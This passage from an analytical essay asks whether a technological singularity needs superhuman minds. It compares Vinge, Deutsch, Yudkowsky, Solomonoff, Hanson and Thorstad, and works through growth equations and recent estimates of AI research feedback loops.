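His main comparison between people and animals, taken at face value, instead gives a reason to think that human-like minds would be enough if they ran fast. He says animals can often adapt no faster than natural selection can work, because changes have to be tried out in the world itself. People can simulate the results of an action in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expects machines that run such simulations "at much higher speeds" to bring about a world as different from ours as ours is from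 the animals'. The advantage in this comparison is speed, which he elsewhere calls weak superhumanity.

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has nevertheless suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. It is hard to think of a test for this, since presumably no chimpanzee knows that it is missing quantum theory. A participant in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online forum discussion, pointed out that if there is something humans can't think of, the most they can do is notice that they are confused. But confusion is poor evidence of such a limit, because people have later explained many things that once confused them, and a problem that has gone unsolved for a century may or may not be beyond human minds.

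Our position differs from the dog's in at least one large way, because language and writing let us handle pieces of thoughts that are too big for us. If a machine printed a correct proof ten million steps long, no person could take it in as a whole, but a trained person could check any single step and a team with computers could check them all, whereas a dog can't check one step of even the shortest proof. This ability to work in pieces makes a gulf as wide as the one between dogs and us less likely above us than below us. A narrower gulf is still possible, since a person who can check every line of a proof may have been unable to find it.

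### The gap between chimpanzees and people

The evolution of our own ancestors offers better evidence than dogs do. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses it to estimate how much effort it takes to produce a better mind. Evolving *Homo sapiens* from *Homo erectus* did not take ten times as long as evolving *Homo erectus* from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ape-like ancestor. If each substantial gain in mental ability had required exponentially more effort than the last, the later step should have taken far longer. Yudkowsky concludes that the returns on improving minds had not begun to diminish steeply by the time ours evolved.

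He adds that nothing people have achieved since, including agriculture, science and computers, has let them grow larger brains, speed up their neurons or improve how their brains learn. A machine could make all three improvements to itself, so its growth should be much steeper than ours.

The difference between chimpanzees and people is probably the best evidence that quality can matter more than numbers. Both have had the same few million years to evolve since they split from a common ancestor. A human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and its neurons are not noticeably faster. Yet people have been to the Moon, and it is hard to believe that even three billion times as many chimpanzees would have got there. If a similar change in design could produce minds better than ours, many human-level machines might compare with one such mind roughly as many chimpanzees compare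 with one engineer.

The evidence has weaknesses. The time evolution took is a crude measure of how much work it did, which also depends on population size and the strength of selection. Yudkowsky calls the short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", though he says a more careful version reaches roughly the same conclusion. The difficulties that natural selection faced are also a poor guide to those that engineers will face.

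Culture is a bigger problem. The engineer in the comparison had teachers, books and a language, and someone who grew up without them would not design a rocket either. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that cultural growth and the slow rise in IQ scores could by themselves carry humanity far beyond its present intelligence. Chalmers replied that this would take too long. IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years, and he saw little reason to expect culture to produce a leap as large as the one from mouse to human within centuries. He did not dispute Hanson's observation that the intelligence of human communities had grown by about that much over the last 100,000 years. Human brains changed little during most of that time. So the gap between chimpanzees and people comes partly from a brain that can build on what others have learned, and partly from the enormous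 amount that human brains have since learned. Human-level machines would already have the equivalent of that brain and would inherit the learning.

Yudkowsky also sets out the opposite view, on which better minds would achieve rather little. For most interesting tasks in computer science, a steady improvement in results takes exponentially more computing. If a machine puts work w into improving itself, the return may grow only as log(w). Reinvesting that return gives log(w + log(w)), which is barely larger. If w is a million units, the first return is about 13.8 (using natural logarithms), and reinvesting it adds only about 0.00001. On this view, the easy discoveries are gone, and millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only logarithmically more than one. The history of our ancestors is evidence against returns diminishing this steeply, but only up to the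 level of *Homo sapiens*, because there are no data above it.

Even if Yudkowsky's argument succeeds, it doesn't show that every kind of singularity needs better minds. He distinguishes Good's intelligence explosion from a general speed-up in the economy, which he notes is also often called a singularity. In one of Hanson's models, an economy run by emulated human brains doubles every few months, though no mind in it is smarter than a person. Yudkowsky grants that this would be startling, but objects that the model doesn't address what happens once smarter minds arrive.

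### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch agrees that making a dog think faster would achieve nothing, but he thinks animals tell us nothing about what minds could exist above ours. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in a passage that *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* reproduces, he answers Rees with a dilemma. If some aspect of reality is beyond us because our brains are too slow or hold too little, computers can help, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If we could not grasp it even with unlimited help of that sort, then Deutsch says Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

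He concludes that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that has an explanation. He expects any true AI to be one too, and therefore a person who doesn't differ in kind from us. He calls this last part a guess, and only tentatively assumes that there are no intermediate levels.

In the interview with Patel, Deutsch bases the claim about hardware on the theory of computation. The brain is Turing-complete, meaning that it can run any program a computer can, given enough time and memory. If an alien had a special organ for mathematical insight, the organ would have to work by exchanging signals with the rest of the alien's brain, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same job for us. The only remaining hardware limits are speed and memory, and Deutsch thinks people could match any other being in both.

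On this account, dogs and chimpanzees lack the right program. Deutsch guesses that an ape's brain could hold a full human intellect if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons. Humanity's ancestors acquired the program in a single jump, and there is no further jump to make. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a sympathetic account of his ideas, quotes him as saying that "there can be only one type of person".

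Patel saw a limited kind of creativity in a cat that climbs onto a kitchen counter and jumps onto a door handle to open the door, which it has never seen another cat do. He reasoned that if cats can have limited creativity, ours may be limited too, only less so. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program for acting in unfamiliar places, as a wolf's do when it chases a rabbit through trees it has never seen. He thinks the chase takes more programming than telling a story around a campfire, but that only the storytelling is creative.

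That reply protects his theory, but it also shows how little we can learn from comparing people with animals. People would be able to explain things that apes can't whether there is a single threshold between them or a long ladder with people partway up it. Vinge and Deutsch can therefore agree about everything a dog does and still disagree about whether there is a threshold or a ladder.

Deutsch's argument is weakest in the second half of his dilemma. Something that people can't explain may still have an explanation, which some other mind might understand in a perfectly natural way. Deutsch answers that anyone who calls something impossible must explain why, and that the claim is arbitrary otherwise. This is reasonable about the burden of proof, but it doesn't establish that people are universal. The theory of computation doesn't establish it either, because it covers what a machine can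 compute, and understanding may take more than computing. One of the forum's participants said that with an endless notebook and endless time, he could perhaps work out a value of a very fast-growing function and still have no idea what the result meant.

### What "in principle" leaves out

Even if Deutsch is right that people could in principle explain anything explicable, minds could still differ in intelligence. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a blog post about his claim, objects that he confuses what a system could do without limits with what it actually does. Two computers can both be Turing-complete while one is a billion times faster. Chalmers made a similar point against a different opponent in his reply. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same class of computing system, he noted, but they are not equally intelligent in any ordinary sense,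 and there may be plenty of room in that class above Einstein.

Time is the most obvious thing missing from some people's argument that no machine could have thoughts beyond ours because a person could run any program by hand, with pencil and paper. By Bostrom's estimates, a brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second. A person completing one operation a second without sleep would need between 3.2 million and 3.2 billion years to work through one second of a brain's activity. For the higher figure, all eight billion people alive would need about 145 days, even if they could divide the work perfectly.

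The person with the pencil would not be doing the thinking. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who follows written rules for answering Chinese messages and never learns a word of Chinese. If somebody simulated a superhuman mind in this way and the simulation designed a better computer chip, the design would be as good as any other, but the simulated mind would have produced it, with the person serving as hardware. Hand simulation therefore shows at most that very patient humans could run a superhuman mind, not that human minds are enough for a singularity.

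Working memory is a second limit. A problem with twenty interacting parts has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Someone can list them all on paper, but still has to notice that the ninth, twelfth and seventeenth parts together cause the trouble. A mind that could keep all twenty in view might see it immediately. According to Deutsch, this is only a matter of capacity, which people could add to their brains. Perhaps they could, but a participant in the forum discussion thought that his enlarged future self might understand anything and still be unable to explain it to his present self. And if people have to be enlarged before they can do the work, then ordinary human minds are not enough for it.

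The hardest part may be coming up with the idea. There are about 5 × 10^147 ways to write 100 characters with an alphabet of 30 symbols, and the most important sentence in next century's physics may well be among them. A machine that printed them all in order would in principle reach that sentence, but it would be useless. Research depends on which ideas come to mind early, and two minds that could both eventually reach every idea may differ enormously in which ones they reach first. When Patel asked whether adults who can't add up a bank deposit slip could learn about quantum computing if their culture were different, Deutsch said yes. He compared them with an acquaintance who wants to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. If a mind can be universal and never learn Mandarin, it can also be universal and never discover how to build a better mind. Deutsch says of progress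 in general that our unlimited horizons do "not guarantee that we will get anywhere".

These points limit what Deutsch's claim can settle, but they don't refute it. He claims only that people and machines have the same range, which rules out a mind whose thoughts we could never share with any amount of help. But Bostrom's quality superintelligence only has to do what humans cannot do in practice, so a mind with a vast working memory and a talent for picking good ideas might qualify even if Deutsch is right.

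### What would follow for "require"

The consequences depend on which sense of "require" is meant. In the table, a "better kind of mind" is one with insights that people could not reach however much speed and memory they gained. Vinge suspected that such minds could exist, and Deutsch denies it.

| Sense of "require" | If Deutsch is right | If Vinge is right |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning: without superhuman minds, the event does not deserve the name | Only minds with more speed, more memory or greater numbers can earn the name, because there is no better kind | Fast minds, networks and better kinds of mind can all earn it |
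| Cause: runaway progress cannot start without superhuman minds | It can't depend on a better kind of mind, though it may depend on speed, memory or numbers | Open: progress may start with human-level minds, if they can build the first better one |
| Outcome: the process will produce superhuman minds | It may produce faster and larger minds, including enhanced people, but no new kind | It will probably produce a better kind, if human-level minds can build the first one |

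If Deutsch is right, the important threshold is at human level. He told Patel that nothing less than a true AI could have had the idea of the smartphone, since most economic value comes from new knowledge. On this view, no number of machines that only imitate people would help cause a runaway, while a universal explainer would already have the kind of mind required.

If anyone ever builds a better kind of mind, minds no better than human must build the first one. So the runaway need not wait for superhuman minds, though Vinge's view may seem to imply that it must. Vinge's own picture of a future without a singularity also places the obstacle before superhuman minds exist. In that future, computer hardware stops improving because people fail to automate its design, a job that human-equivalent systems could do.

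Ordinary minds might also build a better mind without first having its insights. Evolution produced people by variation and selection, without any insights. Engineers who train a neural network specify how it should learn, but need not know what it will discover. So someone can accept everything Vinge says about the dog and still think that human-level machines could start the process, provided they can search well enough and recognise an improvement when they find one. If that kind of search can't reach the first better mind either, neither additional human-level machines nor people working alone will produce it.

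## Many machine researchers of human ability: the growth argument

If machines of human ability can do research, they can work on making computers cheaper, which would allow more machines to be built. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, who studied the mathematics of machine learning, expressed this loop as a pair of equations. Under these equations, the research community becomes infinite at a definite date, which is a singularity in the strict sense, even though no machine is ever smarter or faster than a person.

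### Solomonoff's ten thousand copies

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, estimated that at most several thousand people were responsible for advances in computer science. Suppose someone builds a machine that solves problems about as well as a human in a few fields, including computer science. Training the first machine is expensive, but copying its memory into another costs very little. Solomonoff thought it would then take little more than ten years to make ten thousand duplicates, which would roughly match the human research community. The price of computing was halving about every four years, and he expected it to halve every two years with twice as many researchers.

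Let c be the size of the research community, people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the amount of computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. R is the rate of spending on machines. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as many machine researchers as there are human ones. Then

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

The first equation means that the community grows faster when computing is cheaper, and the second that computing gets cheaper faster when the community is larger. If c stayed at 1, x would have to double every four years, so A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733 a year.

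To see how the community grows, we can eliminate x. The second equation is the same as dx/dt = Acx. Dividing the first by it gives dc/dx = R/(Ac), so c dc = (R/A) dx. Integrating from the start, where c and x are both 1, gives (c² − 1)/2 = (R/A)(x − 1). This rearranges to Rx = A(c² − 1)/2 + R, and since dc/dt is Rx,

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Once c is large, the c² term is much larger than the others, so a community twice the size grows four times as fast. Each doubling then takes about half as long as the one before, and all the remaining doublings together take roughly 2/(Ac) years. Growth is therefore hyperbolic, and c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R.

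Solomonoff calculated that the infinity would come after 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Direct integration gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years, so his figures are slightly too high. Cutting the spending to a hundredth delays the infinity by only about 17 years, because people keep making computers cheaper in the meantime.

With R = 0.1, the community doubles in 5.3 years, is ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9. All further growth happens in the last six weeks. If the owners spent the same money on machines but gave them no research to do, the community's total capacity after eleven years would be only 4.3 times its original level. Spending never rises, so the explosion comes from the machines' research.

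He also estimated when this would happen. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so hardware for ten thousand brains cost $100 billion. At the usual rate of improvement, that price would fall to $100 million in forty years, or about 2025. Someone who then spent ten million dollars a year would have R = 0.1 and would reach the infinity around 2036, if the human-level machine existed by the time the spending began.

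The machines in the final week are the same as those in the first, except that they are cheaper and there are more of them. Solomonoff expected the machines to become much more intelligent than humans, and wrote that some of their most critical capabilities would depend on this. In an afterthought, he also guessed that one large machine would get more done than the same capacity divided among separate scientists, but the equations use neither assumption.

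He also did not believe in the infinity. He warned that infinities like this one in science usually indicate that the equations break down as the infinity approaches. The weak point was the assumption that the price of computing would keep falling. Its fall had depended on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. He could see enough new ones coming for several more orders of magnitude, but beyond those he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". He therefore claimed only that the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years.

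Even that requires x to have risen about 8,700-fold by the time c reaches 100, which would have taken 52 years at the old pace. The price of computing must also be halving every fifteen days by then. The 8,700-fold rise is roughly within the several orders of magnitude he could foresee. Halving every fifteen days is harder to believe if every improvement needs new chips.

### More workers against harder problems

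Solomonoff assumed that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and that progress never gets harder. Both assumptions are doubtful, and we can relax them by rewriting the second equation:

d(ln x)/dt = A c^λ x^(−β).

The parallel exponent λ measures how much research gains from more workers. If λ is 1, doubling the workers doubles the rate of progress, and if λ is 0.75, doubling them raises the rate by 68%. λ is usually below 1 because researchers partly duplicate or obstruct one another's work. The difficulty exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder as technology advances. If β is 0.5, each doubling of x cuts what the same community achieves in a year by 29%, and if β is 1, each doubling halves it. Solomonoff's model is the case λ = 1, β = 0.

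The condition for blow-up follows in five steps, if neither exponent is negative:

1. Since d(ln x)/dt is the same as (1/x) dx/dt, the new equation gives dx/dt = A c^λ x^(1−β).
2. Dividing by dc/dt = Rx gives dx/dc = (A/R) c^λ x^(−β).
3. Collecting the x terms on one side gives x^β dx = (A/R) c^λ dc, and integrating gives x^(β+1)/(β+1) = (A/R) c^(λ+1)/(λ+1) + a constant.
4. When c is large the constant no longer matters, so x grows in proportion to c^p, where p = (λ+1)/(β+1).
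5. Since dc/dt = Rx, the community's growth is also proportional to c^p. Growth of this kind reaches infinity in finite time only if p is greater than 1, which means that λ must be greater than β.

Growth is exponential if λ equals β. The two cases below both have λ = 0.75, one with β less than λ and one with β greater than λ. R is 0.149 in the first case and 0.198 in the second, so that the algebra is exact from the first day.

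| Years | Size of community, β = 0.5 | Size of community, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 60 | 25 |
| 30 | 3,400 | 85 |
| 40 | about a trillion | 246 |
| 40.4 | infinite | 256 |

The community with the harder problems is slightly ahead after ten years, because its owners spend a third more. But its doubling time rises from 3.5 years at the start to about 12 after a century, when it is about 21,000 times its original size. A loop that fails the condition can therefore change a great deal before it slows down.

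The same condition applies if the stock of computers is fixed and x measures how efficiently AI software runs. The number of workers is then proportional to x. If we again set the starting number at 1, the growth rate of x is A x^(λ−β), which rises with x only if λ is greater than β.

A different rule for spending can remove the condition. Solomonoff held R constant, but machines that do useful work also earn money, which could buy more machines. If each machine earns the same amount however many there are, then dc/dt = kcx for some constant k, and the same steps make the community's growth proportional to c^(1 + λ/(β+1)). That exponent is above 1 for every positive λ, however large β is, so the community would still reach infinite size in a finite time no matter how quickly progress got harder.

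### Hanson's copied workers

Earnings might not hold up. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Robin Hanson (1998) argued that machines able to replace human labour could raise growth at least tenfold, while their wages fell as fast as computer prices. If that happens, falling wages cancel the gain from cheaper machines, and the last equation reduces to dc/dt = kc, which gives only exponential growth.

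The full version of the model is in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. It starts from a standard model in which an economy makes its output from labour, computers and other capital. A machine intelligence, such as an emulated human brain, counts as labour and adds to the total in the same way as a person. Technology improves at fixed rates that nobody in the model can influence, so the machines contribute nothing to research. The economy's steady growth rate is

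g = (a + s_L n + s_M q) / (1 − s_K − s_M),

where a is the rate at which general technology improves, n is population growth and q is the rate at which computer prices fall. The weights s_L, s_M and s_K measure how much output depends on human labour, computers and other capital. The denominator reflects reinvestment, because output can buy more computers and capital, which produce more output.

Hanson set a at 1% and n at 1.5%, and assumed that computer prices halve every two years, which makes q about 34.7%. The weights are 0.25 for labour, 0.02 for computers and 0.5 for other capital. Before machine intelligence,

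g = (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / 0.48 = 4.3%.

Once machines can do every job, labour's weight of 0.25 moves to computers:

g = (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / 0.23 = 45%.

World output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Most of the increase comes from replacing an input that grows at 1.5% a year with one whose price halves every two years, and reinvestment roughly doubles the effect. If people insist on human service in some jobs, so that human labour keeps a weight of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months. Hanson reports that the main results still hold in a further model where computers take over jobs gradually.

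He calls these estimates conservative because he assumes the machines don't improve technology. But he also assumes that people can build any kind of capital instantly and that it never wears out, which makes the estimates generous in other respects. Wages might fall below what a human needs to live on, although people who owned a fixed share of the capital could still grow rich.

In this model, cheap minds of ordinary ability speed up growth simply because there are many of them. But growth settles at a new steady rate, so there is no singularity in the mathematical sense. Hanson also tried a variant in which technology improves with experience. There, lowering the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and lowering it to 0.24 makes growth accelerate without end. An economy would have to be very finely balanced for a 4% change to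 cause a singularity, and this result probably reflects the chosen numbers more than anything in the world. Hanson kept to the steadier version.

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of emulated brains in far more detail, but many of its emulations run much faster than people, so it doesn't isolate the effect of numbers. The 45% figure also depends on the machines existing. Hanson supported the figure with a projection from economic history, in which the median date for the economy to start doubling every one or two years was around 2025. World output still grows by only a few per cent a year.

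### Ideas that get harder to find

Solomonoff's equations assume that a research community of constant size would keep halving the price of computing every four years. The history of computer chips contradicts this. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. But the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort at the end of the period as at the start. In the notation above, β for chips is well above zero.

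The philosopher David Thorstad uses this finding in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, which Harris (2024) condenses in *Summary*. Thorstad points out that Bostrom made the same mistake as Solomonoff when he claimed that a roughly constant design effort had doubled computing capacity every 18 months. If that were true, any increase in effort would speed up the doublings. In fact, the effort had to grow just to keep the doublings at a steady pace.

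The 18-fold increase in research effort is a weaker objection than it looks. Over 43 years, chip technology doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled a little over four times (2^4.17 ≈ 18). Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of the technology. When growth is steady, this ratio equals λ/β, and a loop is explosive if the ratio is above 1. By this measure, chip research would have been explosive if the chips had been doing the research, even though ideas were getting harder to find.

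The estimates for the whole economy are very different. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) draws on the same work by Bloom and colleagues and takes β for the period from 1930 to 2015 to be 3.1 if λ is 1, or 2.4 if λ is 0.75. Either way, λ/β is about 0.3. At that ratio, the loop would slow down if machine researchers had to finance their own expansion through general technical progress, with a constant budget.

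Harris lists three more of Thorstad's doubts. Any component of AI that is hard to improve could delay the rest, and physical and financial limits will eventually slow progress. Intelligence also seems to grow more slowly than hardware. The largest chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of 33 million, yet nobody would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. One group of researchers found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting.

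This last point is a much stronger objection to predictions of better minds than to predictions of more minds. An owner with 33 million times as much hardware can run 33 million times as many copies of the same program, and none of them needs to be more intelligent. Thorstad disputes the claim that machines will become many times more intelligent than the cleverest human within months or years. Someone could share all his doubts about that and still expect machines of ordinary ability to produce a research explosion.

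In reply to Harris's summary, Jaime Sevilla, of the research institute Epoch AI, said that standard models of growth predict a hyperbolic rise if AI can do most useful tasks and money can buy more AI workers, even when ideas get much harder to find. Like the case above in which machines' earnings buy more machines, Sevilla's depends on what happens to those earnings. Thorstad answered that his paper was about a technological singularity, not an economic one, and that a growth rate that has jumped to a higher level is different from one that keeps rising. He is right about the second point, and Hanson's 45% is an example of a rate that has jumped. Thorstad also said that he had never presented diminishing returns as decisive, only as one of five reasons to ask for a strong argument from the other side.

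### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that research could speed up enormously without an explosive feedback loop in the wider economy. The number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year. They estimate that software improvements let the same hardware run about ten times as many AI systems of the same ability each year, and that the hardware available to run them grows 2.5-fold a year. Together these would multiply the AI population by 25 each year. If AI systems match humanity's research output while these trends still hold, the combined research output of humans and AI will grow at about that rate.

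They describe this as growth 600 times faster than that of human researchers, because 2,400% is 600 times 4%. Measured by doublings, the ratio is only roughly 80, since the AI population would double about 4.6 times a year and the human one doubles about every 18 years. The tenfold gain from software rests partly on evidence that the price of matching an old model's score on a test called MMLU fell 500-fold in under three years. But a cheap model that equals an older one on a test may still be worse at research.

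Their calculation of what such growth would achieve uses λ = 0.75, so making progress ten times as fast first requires research effort to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Because technology then advances ten times as fast, problems also get harder ten times as fast, and effort must grow by 40% a year instead of 4% to keep up. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by another 29. Achieving a century of progress in a decade would therefore require about 21.5 × 29, or roughly 600, times today's research effort by the end of the decade.

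In the conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement, but research effort still grows fivefold a year. It would pass 600 times today's level in about four years and reach ten million times today's level after ten years, enough for more than 300 years of progress at the old rate. This calculation still sets λ/β at only 0.3. The growth in effort comes from assumed hardware and software trends, and the difficulty of finding ideas reduces the effect of that growth but does not cancel it.

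Taken literally, the scenario would satisfy Kurzweil's opening definition of a singularity, even though its machines are only as good as people. But it assumes that only thinking limits research, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the need for experiments and equipment would reduce the gain. They also expect the real systems to become smarter as well as more numerous, because developers usually use part of each improvement to increase ability.

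### The strength of the loop in AI software

Whether AI systems could sustain such growth by themselves depends on λ/β for AI software. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated this ratio in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of hardware, and ask how many times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

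Their simplest example has a single machine researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same hardware holds two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling instead takes three papers and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and an infinite number of them fit into eight months. The dividing line is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before. In all these cases the hardware holds more and more researchers, but they never get better or faster.

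Eth and Davidson estimated the real ratio by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort. For most fields, they used Epoch's analyses.

| Field | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (plausible range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
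| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Davidson had earlier estimated the ratio at about 7 for computing hardware and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, though both estimates may be too high. The estimate for graphics chips agrees with the calculation from Bloom's factor of 18.

The evidence behind the table is thin. Efficiency in image recognition means the computing power needed to train a system to a given score, which differs from the power needed to run it. Research effort is a count of researchers, whose quality may have changed. The figure for algorithms in general divides a median improvement of 28% a year by 7% annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson advise special caution with it. For language models, which matter most here, they had only a preliminary internal analysis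 from Epoch, which suggested a ratio at least as high as the one for image recognition.

They then raised the estimates, perhaps by up to a factor of two, for improvements that multiply the gains from training, such as better prompting and faster thinking. They made a further increase of about the same size for new abilities that measures of efficiency miss. Their best guess for the ratio was between 1 and 4. They lowered it to between about 0.5 and 2 because all the past gains came while computing power was growing, and a fixed stock of hardware limits how many experiments researchers can run.

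That final range includes ratios below 1, at which successive doublings take longer, and ratios above 1, at which they take less time. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With a ratio of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, so software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year and progress keeps slowing after that. With a ratio of 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If the ratio never fell, all later doublings would also happen within three months of automation.

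The ratio must fall eventually, since software on fixed hardware cannot improve forever. Thorstad criticised Chalmers for inferring a lasting pattern from a few moments in history. The same criticism applies here, because the table covers the past, while the loop needs the ratio to stay above 1 through many future doublings. Eth and Davidson reply that there is no good reason to expect the limit to be just above the first systems that can automate AI research. Those systems will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses before adulthood, which suggests plenty of room for improvement.

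Their ratio also fits a world with only human-level machines less well than their paper-writing example does. They count a new ability as a doubling of software if it adds as much to AI's total output as doubling its efficiency would. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly describes an effective workforce that expands as AI systems get "better and faster" at research. This is sensible for forecasting, but it combines the number of machines with their speed and quality. If new abilities account for a factor of two, removing them from the final range leaves roughly 0.25 to 1. On these rough figures, a fixed stock of hardware running more and more identical researchers would probably not set off an explosion, though it might come close.

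Many machine researchers of human ability could still bring a large one-off acceleration. Eth and Davidson calculate that the hardware used to train a leading AI system could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and many millions within a few years. If each copy matched a leading researcher, they think the doubling time of software might fall from about six months to one or two months. But the first system to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of computation for each second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, until better software reduced the computation needed.

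### Loops that feed one another

Hardware will probably improve along with software, and progress in one can make up for difficulty in the other. In the simplest version, the number of machine workers is the amount of hardware a fixed budget buys multiplied by the efficiency of the software, and the same workers improve both. The two values of λ/β then add up. If the ratio is 0.5 for software and 0.7 for hardware, each loop would fizzle out by itself, but the combined ratio is 1.2, which is enough for blow-up. If the ratio for chips is anywhere near its historical value of 5, even very weak returns in software would not prevent blow-up, as long as the new hardware arrived without delay.

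Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this reasoning to a network of research sectors. Advances in one sector raise the productivity of research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In their simulation, AI does all research on software and only 5% of the work in the other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years.

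Because the 5% is so small, it helps answer the objection that AI would have to take over the economy first. The six years, however, come from what Davidson and colleagues call a simple simulation, which they calibrated to trends in AI progress, so the figure depends on those trends continuing after automation. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if machines take over further tasks fast enough. The result depends heavily on this condition, because research tasks that machines cannot do would otherwise hold back the whole network.

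Forecasts from this line of research are less certain than a date six years away might suggest. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a chance of about 50% that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, about 65% for a loop in which AI designs better chips, and about 80% for one in which it helps to produce more of them. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate a chance of about 60% that software alone compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it compresses more than ten. These estimates are judgements informed by models, and none is the probability of growth becoming infinite.

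The loop in which AI designs better chips is closest to Solomonoff's original picture, where machines multiply faster and faster on a constant budget because their research makes computing cheaper. The chip production loop, which has the highest odds, doesn't depend on new technology. More machines make more chips, which run more machines, and neither the machines nor the chips have to improve. But factories take time to build, however many researchers are available.

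## Fast minds and what they must wait for

In Solomonoff's loop, falling computing costs allow more machines, but each machine still thinks at human speed. The same progress could instead make each machine faster. In his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky calculated that a fixed number of human-level engineers could reach infinite speed in four years. He soon abandoned the four-year figure, but the argument is still useful because it separates the speed of minds from their number and quality.

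### Two years, one year, six months

Yudkowsky started from the observation that human engineers double the speed of computers about every two years. Suppose that engineers of exactly human ability run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, and the two years after that take six months. The total is

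2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

The first n doublings take 4(1 − 2^−n) years. After ten doublings, the engineers think about a thousand times as fast as people, and 34 hours remain before the limit. After twenty, they think about a million times as fast, two minutes remain, and they have worked for forty years by their own clocks. Human engineers took about as long to double the number of transistors on a chip a similar number of times, so up to this point the argument requires no unusual amount of thought, only that it happen within four years.

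Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and points out that either it or an intelligence explosion could logically happen without the other. In his combined case, each generation is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent, so both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within the four years. Speed would increase much more quickly, with the twentieth generation a million times as fast but less than seven times as intelligent. Chalmers expects the laws of physics to stop the process somewhere, though he doubts that human brains are anywhere near those limits.

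A mind running at a million times human speed has a year of experience in about 31.6 seconds. Anything it has to wait for seems a million times longer.

| Wait in the outside world | How long it feels at 50 times human speed | How long it feels at a million times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 50 seconds | 12 days |
| 1 hour | 2 days | 114 years |
| 1 day | 7 weeks | 2,700 years |
| 3 months | 12.5 years | 250,000 years |

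### Do faster engineers make faster chips?

Robin Hanson objected on a mailing list, in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (1996), that computer power is not the same as smartness. Another member of the list replied that it doesn't have to be, because once computers equal people, more speed is enough. This reply is fair, because nobody in Yudkowsky's example needs to become cleverer.

Hanson had a better objection two years later, in a debate recorded in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*. The human population had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time of computer hardware had not fallen to match. Nor would anyone expect it to halve if the number of people in computer research doubled next year. However, this evidence is about the number of researchers, and Yudkowsky keeps the number of engineers the same while each does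 two years of work in one. An engineer can build in the second year on what they learned in the first, which two engineers working side by side for one year cannot do. So Hanson's evidence counts more against Solomonoff's equations than against Yudkowsky's series.

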